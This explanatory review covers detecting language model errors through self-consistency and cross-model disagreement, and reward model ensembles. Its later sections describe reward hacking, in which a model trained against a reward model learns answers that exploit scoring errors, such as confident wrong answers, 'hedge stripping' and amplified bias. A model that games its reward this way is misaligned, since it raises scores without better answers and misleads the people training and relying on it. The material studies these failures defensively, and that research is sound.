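A simple way to check a language model is to ask it the same question several times. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models answered each question 50 times. On 77% of the graduate science questions in GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached this level of agreement less often, and its agreed answer was wrong 36% of the time. Some of this consistency came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of them. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop asking, since stopping once the answers had converged cut the number of samples by 60% without raising the error rate.

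A second model can expose mistakes that the first one makes consistently. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a network to extract as much information as possible from the consistency of one model's answers. It did little better than the best existing methods, which suggests that this kind of check is close to its limit. Adding answers from a second model raised the limit, sometimes even when the second model was weaker. To save computation, Xue and colleagues consult the second model only when the first is moderately consistent, accepting highly consistent answers and rejecting highly inconsistent ones without it.

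Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that a second model helps most when the first gives consistent answers, which is when this approach skips it. In their comparison of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, disagreement between models best separated right from wrong answers when the first model was highly consistent. Their uncertainty score is one minus the average similarity in meaning between a model's answers and those of the whole group. If a model's answers have a similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.40 to the group's, its uncertainty is 0.60, compared with 0.05 if only its own answers are considered.

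To measure how well such scores work, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two from each of five models. The mixed group had the higher average AUROC on all ten tasks, by as much as 0.15 on HotpotQA. The benefit for abstention was smaller. When models declined to answer the most uncertain 20% of questions, accuracy on the rest rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA, but fell from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The method is also poorly suited to summaries, because good summaries of the same text can differ. A Llama model graded the answers, so it may have missed errors that it shared with the models under test.

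The second model doesn't have to write an answer of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer and measure its surprise, using the probabilities p_t that it gives to the answer's T tokens:

$$\text{surprise} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.8 gives a surprise of 1.25, and a probability of 0.02 gives 50. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. A second model of the same size from another family worked as well as a much stronger one. On school mathematics, surprise was a weaker signal (0.62), and having the second model solve the problem and comparing the final answers worked far better (0.90).

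The surprise score fails when the second model has the same gaps in its knowledge as the first. For one pair of similarly accurate models on TriviaQA, the surprise score's AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) checks long answers sentence by sentence, because they can mix true and false statements. Its system, FINCH-ZK, gives several models reworded versions of the question, and a judge model checks each sentence of the original answer for contradictions with their answers. The system had an F1 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms) of 65.1 for identifying answers with factual errors, compared with 62.0 when all the comparison answers came from one model. Using several models made almost no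 difference to identifying the false sentences within an answer (49.2 with several models and 48.5 with one).

### Errors that leave no disagreement

None of these comparisons can detect a false statement that both models accept. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often pairs of models make such shared errors, and also found a way to prove without labels that some exist. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error, whichever claim is false. The fraction of claim pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a minimum for the rate of shared errors.

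Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so we can't distinguish them from correct answers without labels. Raising the floor therefore requires labels or assumptions about which claims are true.

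After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that on three datasets, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, while the provable floor was only 2–11%. Classifiers that used the models' internal activations instead of their answers reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. This reduction came from higher accuracy, since the classifiers' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

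The floor gives only a minimum for how common shared errors are, and it identifies only the self-contradictory ones. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector to rank the claims accepted by both models according to how likely they were to be false. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on but fell to about 0.65 on new datasets. A simpler score, based on how close the less certain of two classifiers was to switching its answer, reached 0.77 without any labels for shared errors. The ranking improved with more accurate classification of truth rather than closer comparison of the two models. Combining both models' activations was no better than using the more informative model alone, and the best ranking, with an AUROC of 0.90, came from classifiers trained only to tell true claims from false ones.

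### Reward models and how to exploit them

Disagreement can also protect the training of language models. A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers, usually after learning from people's choices between pairs of answers. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model can learn to give more answers of that kind, which raises its scores without improving its answers. This problem is called reward hacking, or overoptimisation.

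Even random scoring errors can make a system overrate the answer it picks for having the highest score. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The scores are accurate on average, but the top-scoring answer is overrated by about 2.5 points. If five reward models score every answer and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging their scores reduces this to about 1.8 points. An unlimited number of such models would reduce it only to 1.6. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves limits on this overrating that become tighter as the correlation falls, but the result doesn't rule out a bias that all the scorers share.

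Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, note that a plain average still lets the language model exploit a single faulty scorer. They propose two more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score in the ensemble. As long as one member doesn't overrate the answer, neither does this rule. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average score r̄:

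$$\text{score} = \bar r - \lambda\,\text{Var}(r_1, \dots, r_k)$$

The table applies these rules to three answers, with λ = 0.1.

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 6, 6, 7 | 6.33 | 6 | 6.31 |
| Bad answer that fools one scorer | 12, 4, 5 | 7.00 | 4 | 5.73 |
| Bad answer that fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9.00 | 9 | 9.00 |

Averaging ranks the answer that fools one scorer above the good one, while both cautious rules rank the good one higher. All three rules give the highest score to the answer that fools every scorer. The penalty also has to be large enough. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) reports trying λ values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. At 0.01, the answer that fools one scorer would get 6.87 and beat the good answer. The lowest-score rule has the opposite weakness, because it can rank a good answer too low when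 a single scorer wrongly gives it a low score.

### Why reward models share weaknesses

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models, both during training and for choosing among finished answers. Training a language model to score better with one reward model did not necessarily improve its score with another trained on the same human choices, which is a sign of overoptimisation. Ensembles reduced this problem and did better than single reward models. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors on some types of answer.

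A shared pretrained model makes such errors more likely. Suppose that in most of the human choices, the better answer also sounded more confident. A reward model could then learn to reward either correctness or confidence, and its pretrained features influence which one it learns. Reward models fine-tuned from the same network start with the same features and usually stay similar, so they tend to learn the same shortcut. When the language model starts giving confident wrong answers, they all overrate them, and there is no disagreement to penalise. Separate pretraining makes the features differ more, but it takes far more compute, and the models still learn from human choices that rarely separate correctness from confidence.

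Ensembles that use less memory often share even more among their members. For example, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) connects several small scoring layers to one common network and uses the lowest score. An error in the common network can therefore affect every score.

WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the weights of several reward models fine-tuned from the same network with different settings. The merged model takes the same compute to run as a single reward model, but it gives only one score, so it can't show where the original models disagree.

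WARM did not prevent reward hacking in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a study of how training on human preferences can amplify a bias in a language model. The researchers tested it alongside two other reward models designed to resist hacking. The share of biased answers rose during training with all three, and much faster with WARM than with the other two. All three scored biased answers higher than unbiased ones, so optimizing harder for high scores produced more bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as members are added to an ensemble that averages scores, their independent errors cancel out and the language model ends up trained towards the members' average preference, including any bias they share.

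Individual reward models still make many errors that can be exploited. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit scoring errors. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, depending on the model, and every model did poorly on at least one type of exploit. On one type, called "hedge stripping", one model preferred the good answer in only 21.4% of pairs and another in 40%, both worse than guessing. The two models must therefore have both failed on at least 38% of these pairs. Both were built on Llama 3 models, but two cases are too few to show that the weakness came from Llama 3.
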